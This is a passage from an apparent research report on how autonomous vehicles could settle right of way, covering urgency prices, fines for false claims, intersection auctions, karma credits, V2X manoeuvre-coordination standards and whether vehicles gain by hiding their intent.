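| | Coin toss | Price of 2, lost | Price of 3, lost | Price of 3, paid to the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
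| **Ordinary vehicle** | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| **Urgent vehicle** | 4.50 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| **Both vehicles in an average meeting** | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.66 | 3.06 |

If the price is lost, ordinary vehicles always do worse than with a coin toss, because they wait more often and get nothing in return. If it is transferred, both ordinary and urgent vehicles do better than with a coin toss at every price between 1.5 and 4.5. Ordinary vehicles lose an extra 0.15 per meeting by waiting more often, but they receive one tenth of the price on average, which is more than 0.15 when the price is above 1.5.

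These gains are small compared with the gain from having any settled order. In the game of chicken described earlier, two ordinary vehicles with no way to break the tie lose about 10 seconds between them. A coin toss cuts this loss to 3 seconds, and a price saves about half a second more. A price is therefore worth adding only where vehicles already have a reliable way to settle who goes first, or where some have far more at stake than others.

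### Free claims and fines for lying

Later theorists objected that honest signals need not be costly. Lachmann and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example, in which an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost but dies if it signals a higher one. In equilibrium, every animal signals its true quality and incurs no cost, because the penalty for a false signal deters them all from sending one. According to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, the models that seemed to prove the handicap principle relied on narrow assumptions about cost. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested the rival theories on human participants, and its results favour the critics.

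Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use costly signals when their interests conflict and others cannot check the claim, and low-cost signals otherwise. They contrast the sparrow with the peacock. A male sparrow's black bib shows how well he fights and takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test him by starting a fight, and they attack birds that fight worse than their bibs suggest. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates, so his signal has to be costly.

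On the road, a fine could take the place of the sparrows' attacks. An ordinary vehicle gains 1.5 by falsely claiming to be urgent. If one false claim in ten is detected, the expected fine is a tenth of the actual fine, so the fine must exceed 1.5 / 0.1 = 15 to deter lying. In general, it must exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters a false claim |
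|---|---|
| 99% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 1% | 150 |

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (2017) supports the principle with a model in which individuals have no memory of past behaviour and punish whoever has just deceived them. Signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough; otherwise, some deception persists. The model suits traffic because two drivers who meet will probably never meet again.

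The largest fine in the table, 150 seconds, is worth only about 59 cents at €14.10 an hour, the average value of time in one simulation described below. If inspectors caught only one lie in 10,000, a fine of about €59 would be enough, comparable to a parking ticket.

Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. Lachmann and colleagues show that honesty becomes expensive again when receivers sometimes punish honest signallers by accident. A fine is therefore useful only to the extent that the evidence separates true claims from false ones. In the road example, suppose inspectors catch 10% of false claims and wrongly fine 1% of true ones. With a fine of 15, an honest claim costs 0.15 on average, a tenth of the lowest price that would sort the vehicles. If inspectors wrongly fine 10% of true claims, an honest claim costs 1.5 on average, the same as a false one, and the fine works like an ordinary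 price but takes more administration.

This is why fines suit claims about intent, where nearby cameras can record whether a vehicle did what it signalled. Evidence of need is much weaker. An inspector could ask for a train ticket or proof of a hospital appointment, but many people who are really in a hurry have neither, and a passenger with a ticket may have an hour to spare. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to resort to costly signals in one-off encounters and when others cannot verify the claim. Both conditions hold when two strangers' cars meet at a gap and one carries a late passenger.

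The fine also has to apply only to vehicles that overstate their need, not to those that understate it. A vehicle that does not claim priority for a passenger with an urgent need misleads others but does not harm them.

### Auctions for the right to cross

Researchers have been designing auctions for junctions since at least 2007. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, in which approaching vehicles bid money or road credits for the space and time they need to cross. They send their bids to an intersection manager, the computer that controls the junction.

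If the winner pays its own bid, vehicles have a reason to bid less than the crossing is worth to them. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, remove this reason by charging each vehicle for the delay it is expected to cause others. In the road example, an urgent vehicle that goes ahead of an ordinary one would pay 3, however much more it had bid. Bidding less than its true value of 9 would not lower the payment and might lose it the turn. An ordinary vehicle that bid 10 to get ahead would pay 9 to avoid a delay that costs it only 3.

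Setting the payment is harder at real junctions because traffic keeps arriving. A car that loses its turn may then also have to wait for a newcomer with a higher bid, so the winner can cause more delay than it would if no more cars arrived. Rey and colleagues include these future arrivals when they calculate the payment. In their simulations of a four-lane junction, simpler payments based only on the cars already there could reward drivers for declaring less than their true cost of delay. Their method requires the arrival rate in each lane and the distribution of drivers' delay costs, which a manager would have to learn by observation.

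In these auctions the manager keeps the money. Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, simulated a junction where vehicles that gain time pay those that lose it, and compared this with an auction. At low traffic volumes the average vehicle was worse off under the auction than under first come, first served, because it paid the manager more than its saved time was worth. When vehicles paid each other, most were better off, and the average benefit was higher than under the auction at every traffic volume. For road users, the auction price is lost, while payments between vehicles are only transferred, although a city could spend the auction revenue on something useful.

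A bargaining rule sets the size of the payment. Lin and Jabari assume that a coin toss would decide who goes first if the vehicles made no deal, and they split the gain from a deal equally. In the road example, the urgent vehicle loses 4.5 on average under a coin toss and the ordinary vehicle loses 1.5. Letting the urgent vehicle go first reduces their combined loss by 3. To give each vehicle half of that gain, the urgent vehicle pays the ordinary one 3.

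Lin and Jabari found that vehicles generally did worse if they misstated the value of their time while others reported theirs truthfully. Without payments, exaggerating always helped. The first result is encouraging but, as Rey and colleagues point out, not a proof. The rule leaves some room for understating a claim. If the urgent vehicle declared a loss of 5 instead of 9, it would still go first and pay only 2. It can do this safely only if it knows roughly what the other vehicle will declare, but a large fleet that crosses the same junctions thousands of times a day might learn to predict that well.

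*Pay to change lanes* (2019) applies the same kind of bargain to lane changes, where the driver who moves in pays the one who makes room.

Auctions can also slow traffic overall. Lin and Jabari cite two earlier studies in which serving the highest bidders increased average delay when the junction was busy.

### The objection about wealth

A price in money measures willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as need. Suppose a rich passenger is in no hurry but would pay ten times as much as an ordinary passenger to avoid the same wait. A claim is then worth 15 to that passenger, who will make one at every junction. A poor passenger who is late for work may value a claim at 1.5 and never make one. The price then no longer separates urgent passengers from ordinary ones.

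*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines a design in which vehicles can bid for a slot to cross an intersection only above a reserve price. The intersection manager raises this price as demand grows, with no upper limit, so on a busy evening somebody with little money might not be able to enter the auction at all.

Payments between vehicles reduce the problem because people who go first pay those who wait, but poorer passengers still do most of the waiting. Tradable credits have the same weakness because even if a city gave everyone an equal number, richer people could buy more.

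### Credits earned by yielding

Karma schemes try to make vehicles give something up for priority without charging them money. Each vehicle has a balance of credits, which it earns by yielding and uses to go first, and nobody can buy or sell them. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) applies this to cars that meet in pairs at junctions. Both cars bid, and the higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid to the car that waits.

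A karma bid uses up credits that the vehicle could otherwise spend the next time it is in a hurry. Censi and colleagues searched by computer for equilibrium bidding policies and simulated 200 vehicles that held up to 12 credits each and were in a hurry half the time. When vehicles weighted the next meeting about 85% as heavily as the present one, they did almost as well as under a central planner who could see which vehicles were in a hurry. Vehicles that gave future meetings no weight bid all their credits whenever they were in a hurry, often had none left and did much worse, though still better than when coin tosses decided who went first.

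*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) compared paying the yielding vehicle with sharing each payment among all vehicles. Sharing worked better, especially when vehicles were short-sighted, because it kept them from running out of credits. When vehicles gave no weight to the future and paid each other directly, one vehicle at a time ended up with all the credits, and the rest again settled priority by coin toss. With far-sighted vehicles, both rules came close to the best possible outcome.

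They also tested a case where one vehicle in ten was urgent half the time and the rest were urgent 10% of the time. The vehicles that were urgent more often went first in 68% of their meetings under a planner that always favoured the more urgent vehicle, and in 44% under karma.

This is a good defence against false claims, since a vehicle gains no extra priority by claiming urgency all the time. It is also the scheme's main limitation, because a car that often takes people to hospital would get no more than its share either. Karma makes each vehicle choose which of its own trips matter most, but it cannot be used to show that one person's trip matters more than another's.

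People find these choices harder than the theory assumes. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024), 400 people played 50 rounds in groups of 20 for real money. Each player started with 9 credits and met a random opponent in every round. In half the groups, winning a round was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the others, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Some players could bid any amount, while others could bid only half their credits or nothing.

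| Value of winning | Permitted bids | Average gain over a coin toss | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Half or nothing | 5.1% | 33% |
| 1 or 5 | Any amount | 5.4% | 33% |
| 1 or 9 | Half or nothing | 10.7% | 50% |
| 1 or 9 | Any amount | 8.3% | 50% |

Each gain is the average for the five groups in that row. The largest possible gain is what players would get if the one with more at stake always won. Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than a coin toss, but they achieved only about 15% to 21% of that maximum. Players' main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake.

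The researchers ranked the players and compared each tenth with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses. Nine of the ten groups did better. The lowest did worse, and it consisted mostly of people who had stopped taking part, for whom the system kept bidding zero.

Software should bid better than these volunteers. Players whose bids averaged within about one credit of the theoretical policy achieved nearly the full gain, and a program can follow that policy exactly. The passenger would still have to tell it how urgent the trip is, but the half-or-nothing version reduces this to a single button and did no worse overall.

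Outside traffic, American food banks have used a similar system to bid for donated food. Elokda and colleagues report that it increased participation and helped donations move more freely. Food banks bid daily, so they have much longer to decide than two cars at a gap. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a road scheme in which commuters also bid daily, for access to priority lanes on a highway. Such a scheme seems a more realistic place to begin than a narrow street.

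### Collusion between vehicles

A payment from one vehicle to another is a real cost only if they have different owners. When two cars from the same fleet meet, the operator pays itself. This does no harm between those two cars, because the operator wants the more urgent one to go first anyway, but the operator can exploit it if yielding cars receive karma directly. An empty car could bid its whole balance against a fleet-mate on a quiet street, and the fleet-mate could then spend that karma to get ahead of other companies' cars.

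Sharing each payment among everyone prevents this transfer but rewards idle accounts. An operator with spare cars could park each one until its balance was full and then put it into service. Elokda and colleagues simulated a small tax on large balances, intended to help short-sighted users, that would also discourage hoarding. Under their formula, a vehicle holding 10 credits pays half a credit each time it is taxed, and one holding 20 pays 2.

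Vehicles might also block the road to collect payments from others. Lin and Jabari simulated a car that stopped in its lane to do this, valuing its time at $1 to $40 an hour, and it lost money in every case. Cars queued behind it until its side of the junction began to win priority, and then it had to pay too. However, an empty robotaxi's time may be worth less than $1 an hour, and they did not simulate values that low.

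### The time a transaction takes

Sorting saves 0.54 per meeting, but that gain disappears if exchanging bids delays both vehicles by 0.23 seconds. For a delay of *t* seconds, their combined loss averages 2.4*t*, because each second counts triple for one vehicle in ten.

Vehicles therefore need to bid before they arrive. Lin and Jabari's junction dealt with vehicles within 75 or 150 metres, a distance covered in 4.5 or 9 seconds at 60 km/h. Players in the karma experiment had 10 seconds to bid and 5 to confirm the result, and active players still missed a deadline in about 10% of rounds. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), software adjusts each bid automatically as the vehicle waits, within a bidding distance that depends on how long traffic has been standing at red lights. But the design assumes that the value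 of each user's time is already known, when this is the private information a price is meant to reveal.

Two robotaxis that are already face to face have missed this stage. They could still exchange bids, and a few tenths of a second would hardly matter after minutes of deadlock. But by then the main benefit would come from settling who goes first, whichever it is, and a free coin toss can do that.

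### People who carry no device

Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of older cars cannot bid or receive payments. *Pay to change lanes* leaves unconnected vehicles to future research. In Lin and Jabari's simulations, average losses rose considerably as fewer vehicles took part.

If the system treats people without a device as making no claim, they must give way to every claimant and get nothing in return. In the road example with a transferred price of 3, an ordinary vehicle loses an average of 1.35 per meeting if it takes part and 1.65 if it has no device. An urgent vehicle loses 3.15 if it takes part. If it cannot, it loses 4.95, which is more than it would lose with a coin toss. Road users without a device are much like the players who dropped out of the karma experiment, except that the dropouts continued to receive credits.

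Always treating people without a device as claiming priority would protect them, but it would also give drivers a reason to leave the device at home. This is a problem for cars but hardly for pedestrians, who did not choose to be without one. It makes sense to limit bidding to vehicles and leave existing pedestrian priority outside the market, so that no payment between two cars changes whether they must stop for someone at a crossing.

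## The case for binding agreements between connected vehicles

A vehicle that wins an auction for a gap still depends on the loser to hold back. Displays and announcements have a similar weakness, because the sender cannot tell whether anyone has understood the message or will act on it. Supporters of binding agreements want vehicles to agree by radio who will do what, and by when, before either moves. One vehicle asks, the other accepts, and both then treat the agreement as binding.

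Engineers call this manoeuvre coordination. It uses V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio, which lets vehicles exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. Its main advantage over a one-way signal is that one vehicle can give something up now in return for the other's commitment to do something later.

### A lane change, message by message

The American standard for these messages is SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), usually known as J3186. *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, turns the standard's general framework into a working sequence for two vehicles. Suppose a car on a motorway is catching up with a truck, and a second car, the helper, is in the way in the next lane.

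1. *Intent.* Every vehicle broadcasts the path it plans to take over the next five seconds. It sends an update when the plan changes noticeably, and otherwise about once a second.
2. *Trigger.* The car behind the truck calculates that it would benefit from changing lanes within five seconds. It also calculates that there would be room if the helper braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed.
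3. *Request.* The car sends a Request every 100 milliseconds. Each one identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives the time of the first Request and the expected finishing time. If no acceptance arrives within one second, the car gives up.
4. *Response.* A helper that accepts sends a Response every 100 milliseconds. A helper that declines simply goes on broadcasting its own plan, starting within 100 milliseconds so that the other car finds out quickly.
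5. *Confirmation and execution.* The requesting car answers with a Confirmation, which it repeats every 100 milliseconds while it carries out the manoeuvre. The helper starts braking when the first Confirmation arrives.
6. *Release.* After changing lanes, the requesting car goes back to broadcasting its plan, which tells the helper that the manoeuvre is over. Both cars also stop coordinating if the lane change is still incomplete three seconds after the expected finishing time, so an attempt lasts eight seconds at most.

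In the version that Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues simulated in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2025), the helper only has to brake for one second, which slows it by 7.2 km/h. After five seconds, a helper that was travelling at 120 km/h is 9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, and it loses about 0.3 seconds in total by the time it regains its speed.

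The Confirmation tells the helper that its acceptance arrived. Without it, the helper might brake for a car that had abandoned its request. Some doubt always remains, because the last message in any exchange can get lost. The protocol limits the harm this can do by repeating messages and leaving the risky step until last. The requesting car moves over only after the helper has made room, and it can first check the gap with its own sensors. It therefore doesn't need the 99.5% confidence in a message that a driver needs to pull out in one step.

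### Kept agreements that still fail

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated this sequence on a five-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane change completed** | 62 | 55 | 43 | 27 |
| **Helper busy with another manoeuvre** | 9 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
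| **Messages lost** | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Agreed, but not carried out as planned** | 28 | 37 | 43 | 48 |

The radio rarely failed, but in the densest traffic 64% of the agreements did not lead to the planned lane change. Usually the requesting car ran out of time because other vehicles had braked or changed lanes, and the helping car had slowed down for nothing. A stronger commitment would not have prevented this, because both cars had kept to the agreement.

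The vehicles in this simulation also refused requests for help only when they were busy with another manoeuvre, never to keep their place in traffic. The results therefore show what cooperative vehicles can achieve, but not how often vehicles from competing companies would agree to help. Some of the refusals in dense traffic came from cars repeating their requests, because the software did not make them wait after a refusal.

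### How much shared plans help

Many of these failures began with a poor forecast. A car that predicts the traffic ahead will hold its speed may request a gap it won't be able to use. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' 2025 simulation tested how much better cars do when they share their plans.

They used the same kind of five-kilometre motorway, with desired speeds of about 120 km/h for cars and 80 km/h for trucks. They kept attempts at least 500 metres apart, so that helpers were almost never busy. Knowing others' plans raised the success rate from 57% to 85% with 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and from 41% to 79% with 25. A stationary vehicle in the right-hand lane changed the number of attempts, but the trends were similar.

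The gain at the lower density came mostly from avoiding requests that would have failed. Failed attempts fell from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour, while completed lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4. Avoiding failures still matters because each one can make a helping vehicle brake for no reason. For the denser traffic, the published counts do not match the percentages. Without shared plans, 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures per vehicle per hour give a success rate of 50%, not the published 41%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

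These figures are best read as an upper bound. The simulated car calculated other vehicles' plans instead of receiving them in messages. It used the same driving rules that the simulator used to move those vehicles, for all traffic up to 500 metres ahead, so its knowledge was nearly exact and no vehicle could misstate its plan. On a real motorway, all of those vehicles would need radios and would have to keep to the paths they had broadcast. The baseline was also a simple forecast of constant speed, which is easier to beat than the prediction software in a modern robotaxi.

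### The European version

The telecommunications standards body ETSI describes Europe's counterpart to J3186 in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). Each vehicle broadcasts the path it is following, and if a vehicle with priority is in its way, it can also broadcast the path it would prefer. The European scheme includes proposals from roadside units and control centres, whereas J3186 covers only agreements between vehicles.

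Traffic law determines which of two vehicles with conflicting paths has to adapt. The vehicle with priority may make room anyway, and in the basic version it accepts a request by changing the path it broadcasts. An extended version adds explicit acceptances and refusals. If the conflict persists, every vehicle involved uses a fallback, typically slowing down. This is safe, but two vehicles that slow down for each other can end up in the stand-off that the agreement was meant to prevent.

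When two vehicles have an equal right to move into the same lane, the first to broadcast its intention gets the new gap. This breaks the tie but also rewards vehicles for claiming gaps as early as they can.

Vehicles can attach a "cooperation cost" to each path. A value of −1 marks the best path a vehicle could take if everyone else made way, and +1 marks the path requiring the most effort it would make for another vehicle. ETSI expects each manufacturer to use its own formula, so the same path can have different values for two brands. Vehicles could also exaggerate their need, since they lose nothing by doing so.

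### Why "I want to pass" adds so little

A request is even less informative when everyone nearby can guess it. Baumann, Beyerer and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic*, studied roadworks that block one side of a two-way street, forcing drivers on that side to use the oncoming lane. In dense traffic, they can do so only if someone on the free side stops for them. An "I want to pass" message adds little, because every driver in the blocked queue obviously wants to pass. At most, it identifies the sender as another user of the system.

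Drivers on the free side have a better reason to hesitate, because if they stop for one car, they may have to wait while ten more follow it through. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the hard part is limiting the delay to the vehicle that yields, and they designed a protocol around a promise to stop.

The first connected car on the free side sends an invitation. Its passengers have already chosen the largest number of cars they are willing to wait for, say five. Connected cars in the blocked queue reply with their positions, which might be second, fourth and seventh. The inviting car picks the fourth, the furthest back within its limit, and asks it to stop when it reaches the front. Once that car accepts, the inviting car stops and flashes its headlights to show human drivers that it is yielding. Up to three cars go through, the fourth stops as agreed, and the free side moves again. The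 fourth car has gained three places in the queue, and the inviting car stopped only after the agreement had limited its wait.

Baumann and colleagues simulated this with proportions of connected cars from 0% to 100%, in steps of two percentage points, and with many combinations of patient and assertive human drivers. The flow generally approached an even split between the two sides as the proportion of connected cars rose. In one case, however, connecting a tenth of the cars made the split less even, raising the free side's share of the traffic from 54% to more than 61%. Human drivers had been letting through groups of eight or more, and passengers with low limits cut those groups short. The simulation counts vehicles rather than seconds, so it cannot show how much time anyone saves.

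Even with a limit, the inviting car still bears some loss, and the researchers deliberately leave out any reward for it. Early results from their project suggest that most potential users would give up some time to help overall traffic if their loss were limited. The researchers are unsure how well this predicts everyday behaviour, and mention discounts on fuel or charging as a possible incentive.

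### What holds a vehicle to its promise

Many agreements need no enforcement. In the game of chicken, once two vehicles have agreed that one yields and the other goes, each would lose by doing anything else. A vehicle that has braked to let another change lanes has already taken on most of the delay, so it gains little by closing the gap again.

The fourth car in the blocked queue has a much stronger incentive to break its promise. By the time it has to stop, it has already gained its three places, and it would save more time by following the third car through. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, its promise is not self-committing. The simulated cars always stopped because the researchers programmed them to, but another company's vehicle might not stop.

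A digital signature on a radio message shows that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody has altered the message, but it gives no assurance that the sender will brake. Reputation is a weak substitute. Vehicles protect their occupants' privacy by changing the identity numbers they broadcast, so after a change, other vehicles cannot recognise one that broke a promise last week. ETSI wants special handling of these changes during a joint manoeuvre, since a new number halfway through could disrupt it.

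Signed messages are more useful as evidence. A signed acceptance, together with later broadcasts of the car's position and speed, could show whether the car stopped as promised. Suppose breaking the promise saves 30 seconds, worth about 12 cents at the value of time used earlier for fines. If half of all breaches are detected, any fine above 24 cents removes the gain. ETSI's security requirements include detecting and reporting misbehaviour, but no penalty for it. Robotaxi companies could agree on one by contract, much as they might agree on payments for going first.

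An operator could also commit to a promise by writing its driving software so that its vehicles cannot break it. Other companies would need a reason to believe this commitment, such as an independent inspection of the software and of every update that affects the promised behaviour.

No agreement should oblige a vehicle to cause a crash. In ETSI's scheme, each vehicle remains responsible for its own movements and relies on its own sensors, even after it has accepted a proposal. This restricts what vehicles can safely agree to. ETSI gives the example that slowing down is unlikely to put a vehicle in danger, whereas driving closer to the vehicle in front does. A car that has slowed down loses some time if the other vehicle breaks the agreement, but a single broken agreement could kill someone when two streams of traffic are crossing at speed through gaps arranged by radio. For now, it is sensible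 to limit agreements to manoeuvres in which a broken agreement would only cause delay.

### Vehicles that give orders

An ambulance cannot negotiate with every car in its path, so ETSI has a separate "prescriptive" class of messages for police, rescue services, road maintenance crews and others with special permission from an authority. In one example, a police motorcyclist orders one car to follow and pull over, a second vehicle to slow down and make room, and a third to stay in its lane.

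A vehicle that receives such an order still checks and answers it, but may have to comply unless a recognised exception applies. A vehicle that refuses to pull over for the police has to give a clear justification. For orders from roadside units, ETSI suggests that vehicles might have to record why they did not comply, so that an authority could check later. It also sketches a ranking of orders, with police interceptions first, safety and emergency response next, and public transport priority much lower.

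These orders do by radio what a siren does by sound, but a forged permission would be more dangerous than a stolen siren because someone could use it to stop or redirect driverless cars. ETSI asks for stronger protection against impersonation, especially for this type of message.

### Streets where most people have no radio

An agreement needs at least two connected vehicles, so agreements are rarely possible when few vehicles have the radio. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts the share of vehicles in China with the country's main type of V2X radio at about 4% in 2025. If 4% of the cars on a street had a compatible radio and cars met at random, both would have one in about one meeting in 600. At 25%, the share TechInsights forecasts for 2030, it would be one in 16.

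The design by Baumann and colleagues works better because the inviting car can choose a partner from the queue. With a limit of five, the partner can be any connected car from second to fifth place. The first car cannot be the partner because there is no car ahead of it to let through. The chance of finding a partner is then 15% if 4% of cars are connected, and 68% if 25% are.

A roadside unit can reduce the requirement further. ETSI describes a junction where a car waiting to turn left is holding up the traffic behind it. A camera detects the car's indicator, and the roadside unit sends an oncoming connected car a request to slow down and open a gap. The turning car needs no radio, and its driver can treat the gap like any other. If the oncoming car declines the request, the driver waits for the next opening.

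Road users outside the agreement can still disrupt it. Another driver may take the gap that a cooperating vehicle has made, or a cyclist may ride through it. ETSI says that vehicles must be able to detect road users who have no radio. It also suggests that messages should indicate whether a person or software is driving, because this affects how reliably a vehicle will carry out what it has agreed. In bad weather, in chaotic traffic or where there are many pedestrians, ETSI suggests that vehicles might not start coordinating at all. That is sensible, but it would rule out coordination on many of the crowded city streets where robotaxis work.

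### What is in use in late 2026

J3186 has been available since March 2023, but the European standard took longer. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) describes a practical implementation for cars cutting in, and in January it still listed ETSI's specification as ongoing. According to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, ETSI has also decided to let vehicles include their planned path in the routine messages that report their position and speed.

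Most deployment figures cover V2X radios in general. A car with a radio may only report its position or warn of hazards, so these figures overstate how many vehicles could negotiate a manoeuvre. China has the most ambitious government programme, with more than 11,000 roadside units and full coverage in 20 cities, but TechInsights counts fewer than 30 mass-produced models with the radio. In the United States, the Department of Transportation's plan sets phased deployment goals up to 2036, according to the market-research firm Global Market Insights. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the technology, presents a district in Atlanta as the first American example of large-scale deployment.

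Cars from different regions may not be able to exchange messages. Two families of V2X radio use the same spectrum but are incompatible, as Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* explains. Europe and Japan have mostly used one based on Wi-Fi, while China and the United States favour C-V2X, which is based on mobile-phone technology. C-V2X accounted for 82% of V2X units shipped for vehicles in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, according to ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025). That growth came largely from China and does not mean the world has settled on one system. TechInsights' *Recent Government Proposals and Requirements Highlight Challenges to V2X Adoption* (2026) found that conflicting policies in the European Union and India still kept deployment fragmented in May.

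No robotaxi company appears to have announced that its vehicles exchange information about their intended movements with another company's vehicles. 凤凰网 claims that robotaxis in Austin cannot communicate with other brands' vehicles at all. This is plausible, but the article cites no company or document to support it.

Robotaxi companies would not have to wait for ordinary cars to adopt V2X. Their vehicles already contact their operators over mobile networks, and ETSI's scheme can use any connection that is fast and secure enough. The companies would still need to agree on common messages and which vehicle reverses when none has priority. The sequence that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested involves only two vehicles, so a jam of three like the one in Austin would need a longer agreement. J3186 allows for this by dividing a manoeuvre into smaller ones, each with its own vehicle, space and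 time. The vehicle with a clear road behind it could back out first, and the others could then move.

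## Whether vehicles gain by hiding or misstating their intent

Vehicles can coordinate manoeuvres by radio only if they report their positions and plans truthfully, and lights and free messages also depend on honesty. The risk of a crash gives every vehicle some reason to be honest. But a car may gain by giving no warning of a lane change until it is already moving across, and a car that reaches a junction second may gain by reporting that it arrived first.

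### A lane change in front of a stranger

*Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) simulates a lane change as a game between two selfish vehicles. A joining vehicle is trying to move into the next lane ahead of a main-lane vehicle approaching from behind. The main-lane vehicle either slows to let it in or speeds up to block it, and the joining vehicle then joins or waits.

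The joining vehicle cannot see whether the main-lane driver is attentive (75% probability) or cooperative (60%). If the vehicle moves in, an attentive and cooperative driver follows at a suitable distance, while an attentive but punitive one tailgates. A distracted driver may carry on for five to eight seconds as if nothing had happened. These rates are deliberately exaggerated to make the effects easier to see. For comparison, observers in Britain saw 1% of drivers using a phone in 2021.

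The joining vehicle knows the average rates and updates them from what it sees. An attentive driver makes eye contact 90% of the time and a distracted one 5%. The chance that the driver is distracted falls from 25% to about 2% after eye contact, and rises to 76% without it.

Each vehicle scores zero at best and loses points for four things:

- *Short gaps.* A vehicle that wants a two-second gap and at some point has only one second loses 1 point. A crash costs 250.
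- *Lost speed.* A main-lane vehicle that has to slow from 15 to 10 metres per second loses half a point.
- *Discomfort.* Harsh or uneven acceleration costs either vehicle points.
- *Waiting.* Only the joining vehicle pays for this.

Bitar and colleagues ran three sets of 30,000 meetings. There were no signals in the first set, the joining vehicle could read the other's acceleration in the second, and it could also see eye contact and gestures in the third. They did this under two settings. With full information, each vehicle knew the other's preferences, such as its minimum gap. With little information, each assumed the other was like itself.

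With little information, the full set of signals helped both vehicles, cutting the main-lane vehicle's average loss from 1.154 to 1.017 and the joining vehicle's from 0.967 to 0.827. Crashes fell from 14 to 9 but near misses rose from 63 to 74, and these counts are too small to conclude much from.

However, the researchers fixed the odds of the main-lane drivers' signals instead of letting the drivers choose them. An attentive driver made a friendly gesture 80% of the time if cooperative and 20% if punitive. The result shows that mostly honest signals benefit both sender and receiver, but not whether a driver could do even better by lying.

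### The option to give no warning

*To Signal or Not to Signal?* (Bitar and three co-authors, 2026) extends the game by giving the joining vehicle a choice at the start. It can indicate and let the main-lane vehicle decide whether to make room, or it can start to cut in without warning. It can still abandon the cut-in a moment later.

They compared this optional signalling with a version in which neither vehicle signals and one in which the joining vehicle must always indicate. They ran each version ten times under each information setting, with 30,000 meetings per run. All three versions used the same randomly generated vehicles, so every meeting had an exact counterpart in the other two. A near miss is a gap of less than half a second.

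| | No signals | Compulsory signals | Optional signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full information** | | | |
| Joining vehicle gets in ahead | 50.5% | 50.4% | 63.1% |
| Near misses | 0.44% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main-lane vehicle's average loss | 0.751 | 0.724 | 0.758 |
| Joining vehicle's average loss | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.403 |
| **Little information** | | | |
| Joining vehicle gets in ahead | 52.1% | 52.2% | 64.9% |
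| Near misses | 0.63% | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| Crashes | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Main-lane vehicle's average loss | 1.059 | 0.952 | 0.809 |
| Joining vehicle's average loss | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.435 |

The joining vehicle does best when it may hide its plan, with either full or little information. With full information, its gain comes partly at the main-lane vehicle's expense. The paper's text reports that the main-lane vehicle loses 4.8% compared with no signals, but the published averages give a loss of only 0.9%. They give a similar loss, 4.7%, only in the comparison with compulsory signals. The text also reports that the main-lane vehicle gains 15% with little information, but this too matches the comparison with compulsory signals. The gain compared with no signals is 24%.

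Even with full information, the joining vehicle gains more from the option (0.089) than the main-lane vehicle loses (0.034). A payment between them could therefore leave both better off than under compulsory signals.

With little information, the main-lane vehicle gains mainly because there are fewer crashes. With a penalty of 250 points per crash, the lower crash rate accounts for roughly half of its improvement over compulsory signals. That share depends on the size of the penalty, and Bitar and co-authors did not test other values. They also looked at 115 crashes under compulsory signals in which the joining vehicle moved in despite being blocked. None of the matching meetings under optional signals ended in a crash, and in 87 of them the main-lane vehicle would have let the joining vehicle in.

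Surprise was not always the best choice. The joining vehicle still signalled in 38% of encounters. When it cut in and then gave up, its average loss was about 2.6 times as large as when it signalled and waited.

### Surprise or simply going first

The joining vehicle may gain mainly by visibly committing to go first, rather than by hiding its intent. In the game of chicken, a player who does this leaves the other little choice but to yield. Economists call this a first-mover advantage, and it works only if the other player sees the move. A car that is already crossing the lane line shows its intent more convincingly than an indicator would.

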